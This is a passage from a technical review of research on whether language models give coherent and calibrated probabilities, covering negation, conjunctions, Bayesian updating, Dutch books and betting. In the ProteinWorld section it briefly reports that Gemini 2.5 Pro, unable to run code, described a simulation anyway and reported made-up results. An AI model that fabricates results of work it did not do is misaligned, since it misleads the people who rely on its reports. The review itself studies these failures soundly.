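Jev did worse on some of the other relations than on negation. When it was asked a yes-or-no question about each of the three labels, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than one for 159 of the 160 items. The probability it gave a label this way differed by an average of 0.091 from the one it gave the same label when asked "which label applies?" Jev's probabilities for a list always sum to one, but rescaling the three yes-or-no probabilities to do the same did not remove the difference. The average difference was 0.096 after rescaling.

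PubMedQA allows a rough comparison of calibration and coherence, because Deußer and colleagues used it too, as a choice among three options.

| PubMedQA | Jev | Qwen, first-token |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, choosing from the list | 0.129 | 0.124 |
| Average distance from one, statement and negation | 0.036 | 0.270 |

The two models were about equally well calibrated, but Qwen's negation error was more than seven times Jev's. The studies worded their questions differently, and Li and colleagues used only 60 of the dataset's 1,000 questions, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A developer who chose between the models by their calibration on the list question would not have seen the difference in negation error.

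### How much of the incoherence is miscalibration

Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so "the label is X" is true in exactly a third of the questions that use that form, and "the label is not X" is true in two thirds. We can therefore compare the average answers with these frequencies without knowing any of the correct labels.

| Statement | How often true | Jev | Qwen, verbalized | Qwen, first-token |
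|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.342 | 0.238 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.713 | 0.498 |
| The label is either Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.624 | not asked | 0.435 |

Jev's average for single labels is 0.047 too high. This bias accounts for most of the 0.054 excess in its negation pairs (0.047 + 0.007) and all of the 0.141 excess over the three labels (3 × 0.047).

By the earlier argument, Jev's ECE on "is the label X?" is therefore at least 0.047 for these items, so an ordinary calibration test of that question would reveal the bias. A test of "which label applies?" would not, because the probabilities in those answers always average exactly one third. Deußer and colleagues' single yes-or-no questions, on which Jev leaned towards "no", would not reveal it either. Their multi-label questions, which are the most similar to the questions here, did show a bias towards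 "yes".

The table also shows that Qwen's first-token probabilities are even further below the correct average when the question names the other two labels than when it uses a negation. The word "not" is therefore not the main cause of the error.

Errors in opposite directions on different items offset each other in the averages. We can still calculate their size from the average sum of the probabilities given to a statement and its negation, and the average distance of that sum from one. The average excess over one plus the average shortfall equals the average distance, and the average excess minus the average shortfall equals the average sum minus one.

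| | Average excess | Average shortfall | Share of the error that cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.059 | 0.005 | 16% |
| Qwen, verbalized | 0.088 | 0.034 | 56% |
| Qwen, first-token | 0.015 | 0.279 | 10% |

More than half of the error in Qwen's written probabilities cancels out, as all of it does in the two-clue example. A calibration test of either form of the question may not detect this part, however many items it contains. Qwen could still fail such a test. To be calibrated, it would have to be right 95% of the time when it writes 0.95, which seems unlikely on items whose labels people disagree on. Its nearly perfect average for single labels is also partly luck, since its answers were 0.030 too low on the premise-and-hypothesis items and 0.072 too high on PubMedQA.

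Most of Jev's incoherence is miscalibration on a type of question that a calibration test can easily leave out, so Jev is not a clean example of a model that is calibrated yet incoherent.

### Noise, confidence and wording

Li and colleagues checked several other explanations for the difference between the models, starting with random variation. When they repeated identical requests to Jev, the answers changed by 0.012 on average. To estimate how much incoherence this noise could cause, they compared each pair's sum across the two runs and divided the difference by √2, because it contains the noise from both runs. By this estimate, the sums from a perfectly coherent model with Jev's noise would miss 1 by about 0.013. Jev's actual error was 0.064, about five times as large, and averaging the two runs reduced it only to 0.063.

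Jev could also have looked more coherent because it was more confident. A model that is confident of the label will answer close to 1 for the statement and close to 0 for its negation, so small errors have little effect on the sum. Li and colleagues therefore compared the 253 pairs where the two models' answers to "is the label X?" were within 0.10 of each other. On these pairs, Jev's error was 0.028 and Qwen's first-token error was 0.257, a gap as large as before.

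Jev's error was smaller when it was confident. The error was 0.142 when Jev answered "is the label X?" with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when the probability was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Qwen's first-token error was about as large when it was confident as when it was not. Qwen often gave a label almost no probability but did not give a high probability to the statement that the label did not apply.

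Double negatives were another possible cause. "Contradiction" and "negative" already mean that something is false, so a model might misread "the label is not contradiction". Leaving out these two labels lowered Jev's error slightly, to 0.057, but raised Qwen's to 0.385, because Qwen had done best on the double negatives.

The study doesn't measure how much Jev's answers change when a question is reworded without a negation, for example from "is it true that the label is neutral?" to "does the label neutral apply?", so we can't tell whether negation itself causes the errors. There is some evidence that rewording changes the answers a lot. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event, yet Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, which is almost as large as its negation error. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier audit of Jev on topic classification, where negating a question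 caused an error of only 0.016, no more than rewording it did.

If wording is the cause, Jev is just as incoherent, because coherence also requires equivalent statements to have equal probabilities. But the remedy would be different, because training on negations would not help much if Jev's answers shift with any change of wording.

### Negation in other language models

Li and colleagues tested only one language model besides Jev. Older models did badly on a similar test in Freedman and Toni's *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025). Freedman and Toni had GPT-4o write claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Each claim had a negation, a narrower version and a broader version, which the researchers checked by hand. They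 asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 for written probabilities and averaged five answers to each question, which reduces noise.

| Share of pairs whose sum missed one by more than | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 59% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 53% | 45% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| Average of seven models | 86% | 72% | 64% |

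Telling the models to think step by step made almost no difference, and neither did averaging the numbers GPT-4o might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. With that average, the probabilities of a statement and its negation still summed to more than 10 points above or below 100% on 58% of pairs.

The models also gave the narrower claim a lower probability than the original only 58% of the time, and the broader claim a higher one 72% of the time. These figures somewhat understate the models' coherence, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, and models that favour round numbers produce many ties. Nobody can test calibration on these claims, since most have no agreed answer.

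*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), reports that GPT-5 was almost perfectly coherent on a similar rule. It repeats a study from shortly before the 2020 presidential election, in which Americans judged the chances that Donald Trump or Joe Biden would win particular states. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time playing a person with the age, gender, education and home state of a human participant.

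| | Humans | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from one: Trump wins a state, Biden wins it | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance from one: the four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| Conjunctions rated likelier than one of their parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |

GPT-5 had a large advantage over the models in the other tests because it had its seven most recent answers in its context. The study began with the six questions about single states, so when GPT-5 estimated the second candidate's chances in Ohio, its answer for the first was still in context and it only had to subtract that from 100. The questions also named the other candidate instead of using a negation, which makes it much clearer what the two probabilities should sum to.

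The human participants answered the same questions close together and still missed by 25 percentage points, so GPT-5 used the information better than they did. Its results were just as good in a version about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates, so knowing who had won does not explain them. This is evidence that GPT-5 can keep related answers consistent when they appear together, as GPT-OSS-120B did with stock returns, but it does not show whether GPT-5 would do so in separate sessions. Its successor, GPT-5.1, did not on the forecasting questions described earlier.

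### Coherence from refusing both sides

A model can also look coherent on a test because it never gives a high probability to either a statement or its negation. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) gave small open models 204 sets of premises, each with a possible conclusion. They asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises and, separately, whether its negation did. If the premises are consistent, at most one of the two can follow, and possibly neither does. Their coherence score therefore measures only how far the sum of the two first-token probabilities exceeds one.

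They also recorded how often each model took a side, meaning that it gave one of the two questions a probability of at least 0.6 and at least 0.1 higher than the other's.

| Model | Average sum | Average excess over one | Took a side | Correct when it took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.12 | 0.025 | 7% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.67 | 0.166 | 31% | 51% |
| Phi-2 | 1.16 | 0.195 | 42% | 57% |
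| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.70 | 0.698 | 79% | 35% |

Qwen2.5-3B had by far the best coherence score, but it took a side on only 15 of the 204 examples. It answered "no" to almost everything. Answering "no" to both questions is correct in the 62 examples where neither the conclusion nor its negation follows. In the other 142, a perfect reasoner would answer "yes" to exactly one question, so its average sum over all 204 examples would be 0.70. Qwen2.5-3B's average was 0.12, and it took no side more than 90% of the time, whether or not the premises settled the matter.

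The same score, which counts only sums above one, would have reversed Li and colleagues' result for Jev. Jev's error would have been 0.059 and Qwen3.8-27B's first-token error 0.015, even though Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. In their test, either "the label is X" or "the label is not X" must be true, so a sum below one is just as incoherent as a sum above it.

Models can also seem consistent by being highly confident in almost every answer. Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters how confident it was in its answers to factual questions. Its stated confidence was nearly always close to 1, so it hardly changed when they reworded a question. But the model had often given several different answers to the same question, and when they added up its confidence in each, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

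A forecaster that gave every label a probability of one third and every negation two thirds would pass Li and colleagues' test, even though the test counts errors in both directions. Its probabilities would be coherent but uninformative, so Li and colleagues checked whether the label with the highest yes-or-no probability was correct. It was correct for 63.8% of items with Jev and 56.3% with Qwen's first-token probabilities, compared with about a third for guessing.

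## Conjunctions and paraphrases in factual and everyday questions

People's probability judgments are also incoherent, and psychologists have studied these errors for decades. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used a method from that research to test whether language models make the same errors.

### Sums that should equal zero

The method combines several judgments about two events into a sum that must equal zero under probability theory. Two of the eight sums are:

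$$Z_1 = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

$$Z_3 = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

When people make the judgments, the average result depends on how many more plus terms than minus terms there are. Z₁ and Z₂ have two of each and average about zero. Z₃ to Z₆ have one more plus than minus, and their averages are positive. Z₇ and Z₈ have two more plus than minus, and their averages are about twice those of Z₃ to Z₆.

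Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, and the rest were about political or social events, such as Greece leaving the EU. The models could reply only with a number. All four showed the human pattern, although the larger model in each family came closer to zero.

They also asked each question five times. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, which is also true of people.

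A forecaster who always answers 0.5 would get 0 for Z₁, 0.5 for Z₃ and 1 for Z₇, so we would expect this pattern from any forecaster whose answers lean towards 0.5.

### The Bayesian Sampler

To explain this lean, Zhu and Griffiths used a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. Suppose that someone judges an event by imagining N cases and counting the x cases in which it happens. Because the sample is small, they don't report x/N. They combine it with a prior expectation centred on 0.5, whose strength is β, and report (x + β)/(N + 2β). If the event's underlying probability is θ, the average report is

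$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With ten imagined cases and β = 1, a coherent set of underlying probabilities becomes:

| Event | Underlying probability | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.417 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| B and not A | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 0.500 |

Z₃ is now 0.333 + 0.250 − 0.500 = 0.083 instead of zero. Every judgment contains the same added amount, β/(N + 2β), which is 0.083 here. These amounts cancel in Z₁, which adds two judgments and subtracts two, but one is left over in Z₃ and two in Z₇. The theory also predicts that judgments vary most when θ is near 0.5, because small samples do. In this example, repeated judgments have a standard deviation of 0.13 at θ = 0.5 and 0.08 at θ = 0.1.

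The Bayesian sampler gives incoherent answers because it applies the same prior to each event separately. Before it draws any samples, the prior mean is 0.5 for A, for "B and not A" and for "A or B", but the probability of "A or B" should equal the sum of the other two. Someone with a single prior over all the possible worlds would be coherent.

A rival theory without a prior predicts the same averages. It assumes that the person misreads each imagined case with probability d, so the average judgment is (1 − 2d)θ + d. This is identical to the formula above when d = β/(N + 2β). Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results fit both theories, and they prefer the Bayesian one on theoretical grounds. If the order of the items in a sequence doesn't affect its probability (exchangeability), then by de Finetti's theorem, predicting the next item is equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden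 quantity. Training a model to predict the next word might therefore teach it a kind of Bayesian inference.

But word order matters, and Zhu and Griffiths concede that the assumption may not strictly hold for tokens. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the data are exchangeable. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that this study found that language models violate exchangeability.

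### Where the theory fits newer models

For a statement and its negation, the sampler's pull raises one probability as much as it lowers the other, so on average the two should still sum to one. The sampler therefore can't explain why Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities for a label and its negation summed to only 0.74.

A pull towards 0.5 explains Jev's answers in the same test better. Jev's average for single labels was 0.380 instead of 0.333. A pull strong enough to cause this would lower the average for "either Y or Z" from 0.667 to 0.620, close to Jev's 0.624. But the theory doesn't fit Jev's answers to questions with a negation, because the same pull should also have lowered the average for "not X" to 0.620, and it was 0.674.

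The theory also assumes that coherent probabilities underlie the incoherent answers. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for them inside Gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google. They asked it about dice rolls, whose true probabilities are known. On 480 test questions, the sum of its written probabilities for an event and its complement differed from one by 0.14 on average, but the written probabilities had a correlation of 0.73 with the true values.

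The researchers then trained a small network on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each question. The network had to compress each embedding so that reversing the sign of one number would turn an event into its complement. It was not given the true probabilities. When the researchers converted that number into a probability, the sum for an event and its complement differed from one by only 0.04, and the correlation with the true probabilities was again 0.73. This fits the idea that the model has coherent probabilities but distorts them when it writes them down. The evidence is weak, though, because the training pushed the network towards coherence, and the recovered probabilities had a slightly larger squared error than the written ones.

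Dividing the two written probabilities by their sum made them almost perfectly coherent but slightly increased the squared error. The projection theorem doesn't rule out this increase, because dividing does not give the nearest coherent pair. For answers of 0.10 and 0.01, dividing gives 0.91 and 0.09, while the projection gives 0.545 and 0.455.

Potash provides evidence against a single cause shared by all models. Some of its problems involve a conjunction, a claim that is true only if several linked parts are all true. We can ask a model for the probability of the conjunction directly, or calculate it from the model's answers about one of the parts. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give direct answers that were higher than the calculated ones, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give lower ones. All the models saw the same problems, so a common pull towards 0.5 should have moved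 their answers in the same direction.

The conjunctions were also much harder than the other problems. When these problems described the evidence in words instead of numbers, the two answers differed by the equivalent of about 19 percentage points near 50% for Haiku, 15 for Gemini and 4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. On verbal problems with one hidden cause and no conjunction, Haiku and Gemini were off by only 2 or 3 points.

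### Two-step factual questions

Matta and colleagues tested conjunctions in factual questions. A question such as "where was the author of this novel born?" has two steps, and answering it normally requires getting both right. They took such questions from the MuSiQue dataset and asked a Qwen model the full question, the first step alone, and the second step with the correct answer to the first filled in. They sampled 16 answers to each question and used frequency among those samples to measure the model's confidence.

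They argued that, by the product rule, confidence in the full question should equal confidence in the correct first answer multiplied by confidence in the second. It should also never exceed confidence in the second step alone, which is easier. They tested rewordings and calibration on two other sets of factual questions.

| | Sampled frequency | Verbalized probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the product rule | 0.257 | 0.060 |
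| Full question got more confidence than its second step | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| Average shift in confidence between two wordings | 0.163 | 0.025 |
| Calibration error | 0.251 | 0.778 |
| Ranking score | 0.825 | 0.559 |

The calibration error here is the square root of the average squared gap over twenty bins, which is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins.

The verbalized probabilities look much more coherent but are much worse calibrated. They were nearly always close to 1, and a model that always answers 1 passes the first three tests automatically, because 1 = 1 × 1 and its confidence never changes. A model that always answers c has a product-rule error of c − c², which is 0.25 when c is 0.5 but only 0.056 when c is 0.94. Other rules would detect such a model. For example, if it answers 1 to everything, Zhu and Griffiths' Z₃ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of zero.

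### A coherent model can fail these tests

The tests assume that the model can be right about the full question only if it is also right about the second step. This assumption may not hold if the model is confident in a wrong first step.

Suppose Boris wrote the novel, but the model assigns a 90% probability to Ana having written it. It assigns a 100% probability to Ana having been born in Peru, and splits its probability for Boris's birthplace equally between Chile and Bolivia.

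| What might be true | Probability | Answer to the full question |
|---|---|---|
| Ana wrote it; Boris was born in Chile | 0.45 | Peru |
| Ana wrote it; Boris was born in Bolivia | 0.45 | Peru |
| Boris wrote it and was born in Chile | 0.05 | Chile |
| Boris wrote it and was born in Bolivia | 0.05 | Bolivia |

When the model is asked where the novel's author was born, it answers Peru with a confidence of 0.90. When it is told that Boris wrote the novel and asked where Boris was born, its confidence is 0.50. The model is much less confident on the easier question, but it is coherent because both numbers come from one probability distribution.

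Matta and colleagues argue that the dataset's construction guarantees the logical link between the questions, but it only establishes who really wrote the novel. Coherence depends on every possibility to which the model assigns non-negligible probability. In most of these, Ana is the author, so "Peru" is correct wherever Boris was born.

The product rule has the same problem. It gives 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, far from 0.90, because it leaves out the route through Ana. Potash's test avoids this by summing over all possible states of the hidden step.

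We can work out what coherence does require. Let g be the model's confidence in the correct first answer, m its confidence in its preferred second answer given that first answer, and f its confidence in its preferred answer to the full question. Then

$$gm \;\le\; f \;\le\; gm + (1-g).$$

The lower limit is the probability of reaching the preferred second answer through the correct first one. The upper limit adds the total probability of the wrong first answers, since they could all lead to the same final answer. The product rule is exact only when g is 1. If g is 0.7, a coherent model can miss it by as much as 0.3, which is more than the average error of 0.257. Confidence on the full question can also exceed confidence on the second step by up to (1 − g)(1 − m).

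Matta and colleagues measured all three quantities, so they have the data to count how many of the violations they found fall outside these limits. Without that count, we can't tell how many of the 31% are genuine.

Sampling noise makes the figure even harder to interpret. If the model's true frequencies were 0.6 for the full question and 0.7 for the second step, estimates from 16 samples of each would be in the wrong order about 22% of the time.

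Noise also affects the paraphrase result. The frequencies in two sets of 16 samples from the same distribution would differ by 0.14 on average if the true frequency were 0.5, and by 0.11 if it were 0.8. The reported shift between wordings was 0.163, which the paper attributes to drawing separate samples for each wording. However, there is some evidence of a real effect. In six models, the differences between wordings grew as the number of samples rose from 4 to 16, whereas noise should have shrunk.

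The measure can also miss real changes, because it compares the confidence in the most common answer to each wording, even when those answers differ. A model that answered "Paris" 90% of the time to one wording and "Lyon" 90% of the time to the other would show no shift.

### Were any of these models well calibrated?

Even if all the violations were genuine, the paper would not show that a well-calibrated model can be incoherent. The best calibration error for its main model was 0.251, which is poor, and it was measured on different questions than the coherence tests used.

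The paper also concludes that calibration and coherence are unrelated, because changes that improved calibration did not affect coherence, but some of its own results suggest otherwise. Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its product-rule error from 0.244 to 0.144, though its sensitivity to wording barely changed. Across the five models with both measurements, those with lower calibration errors tended to have lower product-rule errors (a rank correlation of 0.6), but five models are far too few to establish a link.

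The verbalized probabilities of Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smaller models, were both calibrated and coherent, even though they didn't add up to 1. Their calibration error was zero, and their total across the different answers to a question differed from 1 by exactly 1. These figures imply that the model gave every answer a probability of 0 and that every answer was wrong. This is coherent because the correct answer could be one the model never gave. When a list of answers may be incomplete, the probabilities are incoherent only if they add up to more than 1.

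Sampled frequencies may not measure belief at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that the probabilities inside a language model are not probabilities that statements are true, so it's unclear how strongly a model believes anything. Matta and colleagues explicitly assume that the frequency of an answer equals the model's belief in it. They reply to critics that the numbers are unsuitable for decisions that need coherent probabilities, whether the fault lies in the model's beliefs or in how they are measured.

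They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even likelier. Two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would appear about 69% and 31% of the time. This distortion alone could make a coherent model's frequencies violate the product rule.

### The conjunction fallacy

The best-known human error of this kind comes from a question that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first.

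Language models have probably seen this question many times in training, so a correct answer may show only that they recognize it. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave Jev a classic version of the question and an edited one with the same structure. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the classic version and wrong in all 500 to the edited one, giving the wrong option a probability of about 97%.

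They then wrote 30 new scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong 54% of the time. It was always wrong in nine scenarios and always right in eleven. Jev was right 40% of the time when the conjunction came first and 52% when it came second. In two scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed Jev's accuracy from 0% to 100%.

The Bayesian Sampler would not predict this. If it draws the same number of samples for both events, its pull towards 0.5 never changes which has the higher average estimate, so it should make occasional errors when the two are close, not fail every time.

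In these results, Jev chose between options, and the 97% was its confidence in that choice. We can't infer from them what probabilities Jev would give the two events if asked about each separately. Taken as answers to "which is more probable?", Jev's choices are miscalibrated as well as illogical. A calibration test with enough such questions would detect the problem, but one with only the famous version would not.

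Tests that compare the probabilities of the two events have found far fewer errors in general-purpose models. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that on 50 English items, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never gave a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. Haiku's highest rate in another language was 15%, in Chinese. As with the "and" check on forecasting questions, a low rate is only modest evidence of coherence.

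Familiarity can also mislead a model in the opposite direction. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes an altered Linda question whose description states that she is active in the feminist movement. The options are that she is a bank teller and that she is active in the movement, so the second is certain. A model that repeats the answer to the original question might still choose "bank teller".

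### Rewordings and conditional probabilities

Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models follow three rules when answering forecasting questions: equivalent wordings should get equal probabilities, the probabilities of all the alternatives should sum to one, and an event should not get a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. For each rule, they used ten sets of questions and three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-32B.

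When they asked the questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in a single chat, Gemini's rate fell to 10%, and Gemma failed on only one of its 30 sets. Seeing related questions together had the same effect with stock returns. But even a tiny discrepancy allows a Dutch book, so these rates don't show how large the violations were.

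Potash's three wordings differed only in asking "what is the probability that", "how likely is it that" or "estimate the probability that", but the gap between a model's direct and calculated answers changed with the wording in every model. The gap's standard deviation across wordings was equivalent to about 4 percentage points near 50% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Some of this variation is random, because Potash asked each wording only once. When a model reasoned longer about one wording than another, its answers were no more coherent.

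Under Bayes' theorem, how far evidence should shift the odds between two hypotheses depends on how likely the evidence is under each. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested whether language models follow this rule when they are given new evidence in a conversation. They used token probabilities to obtain the odds before the evidence, the odds after it, and the likelihoods, all in separate conversations. Across five families of models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely. The study's score is a correlation, though, so a model that always shifted its odds in the right direction but only half as far as it should could still score well.

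## Agents that update on evidence and place bets

An agent is a program that acts over several steps, so it has to revise its probabilities as information comes in and then choose what to do. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) measures how far models' updates depart from Bayes' theorem and whether the bets models place agree with their own forecasts. It tests seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the open models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small.

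### A diabetes estimate before and after new evidence

The first experiment used 767 patient records, each with up to eight measurements (age, blood glucose and so on) and a diagnosis. Pal and colleagues split each patient's measurements at random into two groups. The model saw the first group and answered T or F when asked whether the patient would count as diabetic. The probability of T as the first token was the earlier estimate, p₁. The model then saw the other measurements in the same conversation and answered again, which gave the later estimate, p₂.

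To work out what p₂ should have been, they also obtained two likelihoods from the model: how probable the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes (ℓ₁) and if the patient did not (ℓ₀), given the first group in both cases. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$p_2^* = \frac{\ell_1\, p_1}{\ell_1\, p_1 + \ell_0\,(1-p_1)}.$$

Suppose a model gives a 0.3 probability that a patient has diabetes, and says the new evidence has a probability of 0.6 if the patient has diabetes and 0.2 if not. After seeing the evidence, the coherent probability of diabetes is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14) = 0.56. If the model answers 0.9 instead, that answer is inconsistent with its earlier ones, whether or not the patient has diabetes.

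The mean squared difference between the stated and calculated updates was 0.06 for Llama, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. That is equivalent to a constant difference of about 24 percentage points for Llama and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least consistent.

Any of the four answers could cause the discrepancy, but the likelihoods are the hardest to give. Any particular combination of measurements is improbable for any patient, and the update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. If the model starts at 0.3, likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01 raise its probability to 0.46, while 0.01 and 0.02 lower it to 0.18. An error of one percentage point in each likelihood can therefore reverse the direction of the update.

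When scored against the actual diagnoses, the earlier estimate had a better Brier score than the later one for every model except GPT-4o, even though the later estimate used more information. For these six models, the calculated update also scored better than the stated one.

If a forecaster's probabilities are correct given what it knows, extra information cannot make its expected Brier score worse. But a coherent forecaster with false views about diabetes could still score worse after learning more, so the decline in performance shows that the later probabilities were bad without showing that they were incoherent.

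Pal and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but the readout may be much of it. A model that has to choose between two answers may put nearly all its probability on the likelier one. Suppose that with half the record, a model gives its preferred diagnosis a probability of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. With the full record, it gives its preferred diagnosis 0.98 but is right only 75% of the time. Its Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.24 even though its diagnoses have improved. A verbalized probability would have been a useful check, but the models often refused to give one for this task.

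### Updating with and without reasoning

The diabetes prompt allowed only one character of output. Filbry and colleagues compared models' updates with and without a chance to reason first.

They began with the Dutch book tests described earlier, in which related forecasts conflicted much more often across separate chats than within a single chat. Some of the conflicts across chats were large.

| Model | First event | Second event | Guaranteed profit on $1 tickets |
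|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 0.50 | A candidate who is not a Democrat wins: 0.55 | 5 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 0.35 | It does not: 0.88 | 23 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026: 0.60 | It controls at least 75%: 0.80 | 20 cents |
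| Qwen2.5-32B | Nvidia's shares close below $140 on some day in 2026: 0.30 | They close below $130: 0.60 | 30 cents |

In the Donbas example, the bettor buys a ticket on "at least 70%" for 60 cents and sells the model one on "at least 75%" for 80 cents. The first ticket pays whenever the second does, so the bettor keeps at least 20 cents. If Russia controls between 70% and 75%, the bettor gets another dollar.

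Because the models were mostly coherent within one chat, Filbry and colleagues put all the evidence in one context when testing how the models update on it. One test, ProteinWorld, uses invented classes of protein. The prompt gives a starting probability for each class, the distribution of each class's properties, and the results of some measurements. The model must give the updated probability of each class.

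One example had four equally likely classes and a single measurement. The measurement had a probability density of 0.354 under the first class, 0.012 under another, and almost zero under the other two. The first class should therefore have a probability of 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave it 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with reasoning.

The main test had eight classes, and the model chose up to six measurements, one at a time. Without reasoning, all five models gave the correct class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program.

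A harder version has no exact formula and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but could not run code. In one example, it described a simulation anyway, reported made-up results, and assigned 0.847 to a class whose correct value was 0.261. When it could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation and answered 0.266.

ProteinWorld supplies the likelihoods, so it mostly tests whether a model can set up and carry out a calculation. Twenty Questions is closer to the diabetes experiment. A model judged how well each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far, and Filbry and colleagues compared these judgments with the result of combining the model's own probabilities for each answer. The judgments and the combined probabilities diverged after a few questions without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

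Updates can also get worse over a long interaction. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games against an opponent with a fixed but hidden strategy. They trained a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the opponent's strategy from a model's internal activations, and treated the probe's output as the model's belief. In the early rounds, these beliefs changed roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. By round ten, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen by more than half, and the updates of the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had become too small.

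### Betting against a market price

In their second experiment, Pal and colleagues used 366 Metaculus questions that opened after all seven models' training data ended. They first obtained each model's probability in two forms, verbalized and first-token. In a separate prompt, they showed the model a market probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and required it to bet.

The right bet depends on what the bettor wants to maximize. A bettor with linear utility values each extra dollar equally, so it should stake everything on the side that the market underprices. With logarithmic utility, the bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of its capital, which heavily penalizes large losses.

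Suppose the bettor believes that an event has probability p, and a ticket that pays $1 if it happens costs m, which is less than p. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of its capital, the capital is multiplied by 1 − f + f/m if the event happens and by 1 − f if it doesn't. The expected logarithm is

$$p\,\ln\!\left(1-f+\frac{f}{m}\right) + (1-p)\,\ln(1-f).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the Kelly criterion, named after the engineer John Kelly:

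$$f = \frac{p-m}{1-m}.$$

If the belief p is 0.6 and the price m is 0.5, the best stake is 0.1/0.5, or 20% of capital. A bettor with $100 buys 40 tickets for $20 and ends with $120 if the event happens or $80 if it doesn't. If p is below m, the bettor should instead stake (m − p)/m of capital on the event not happening.

Before using real forecasts, Pal and colleagues tested whether the models could solve the betting problem for a fair coin priced at 0.25 or 0.75. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed exactly the right bet every time, even though one worked example in the prompt wrongly recommended a stake of $13.30 where the formula gives $40. Gemma 2 9B bet on the wrong side in two of the four cases, so its results on real questions may partly reflect trouble with the betting problem.

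On the Metaculus questions, each model's bets matched its stated beliefs at most 79% of the time, whichever readout or utility function was used. The GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time. Random bets would match those beliefs about half the time, so noise alone cannot easily explain the GPT models' lower rate.

The models also sized their bets poorly. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the optimal bet than a bet of zero would have been. For example, if the best bet is $20 on "yes", a model that bets $20 on "no" is off by $40, while a model that bets nothing is off by $20. This comparison is a little harsh, because the models had to bet.

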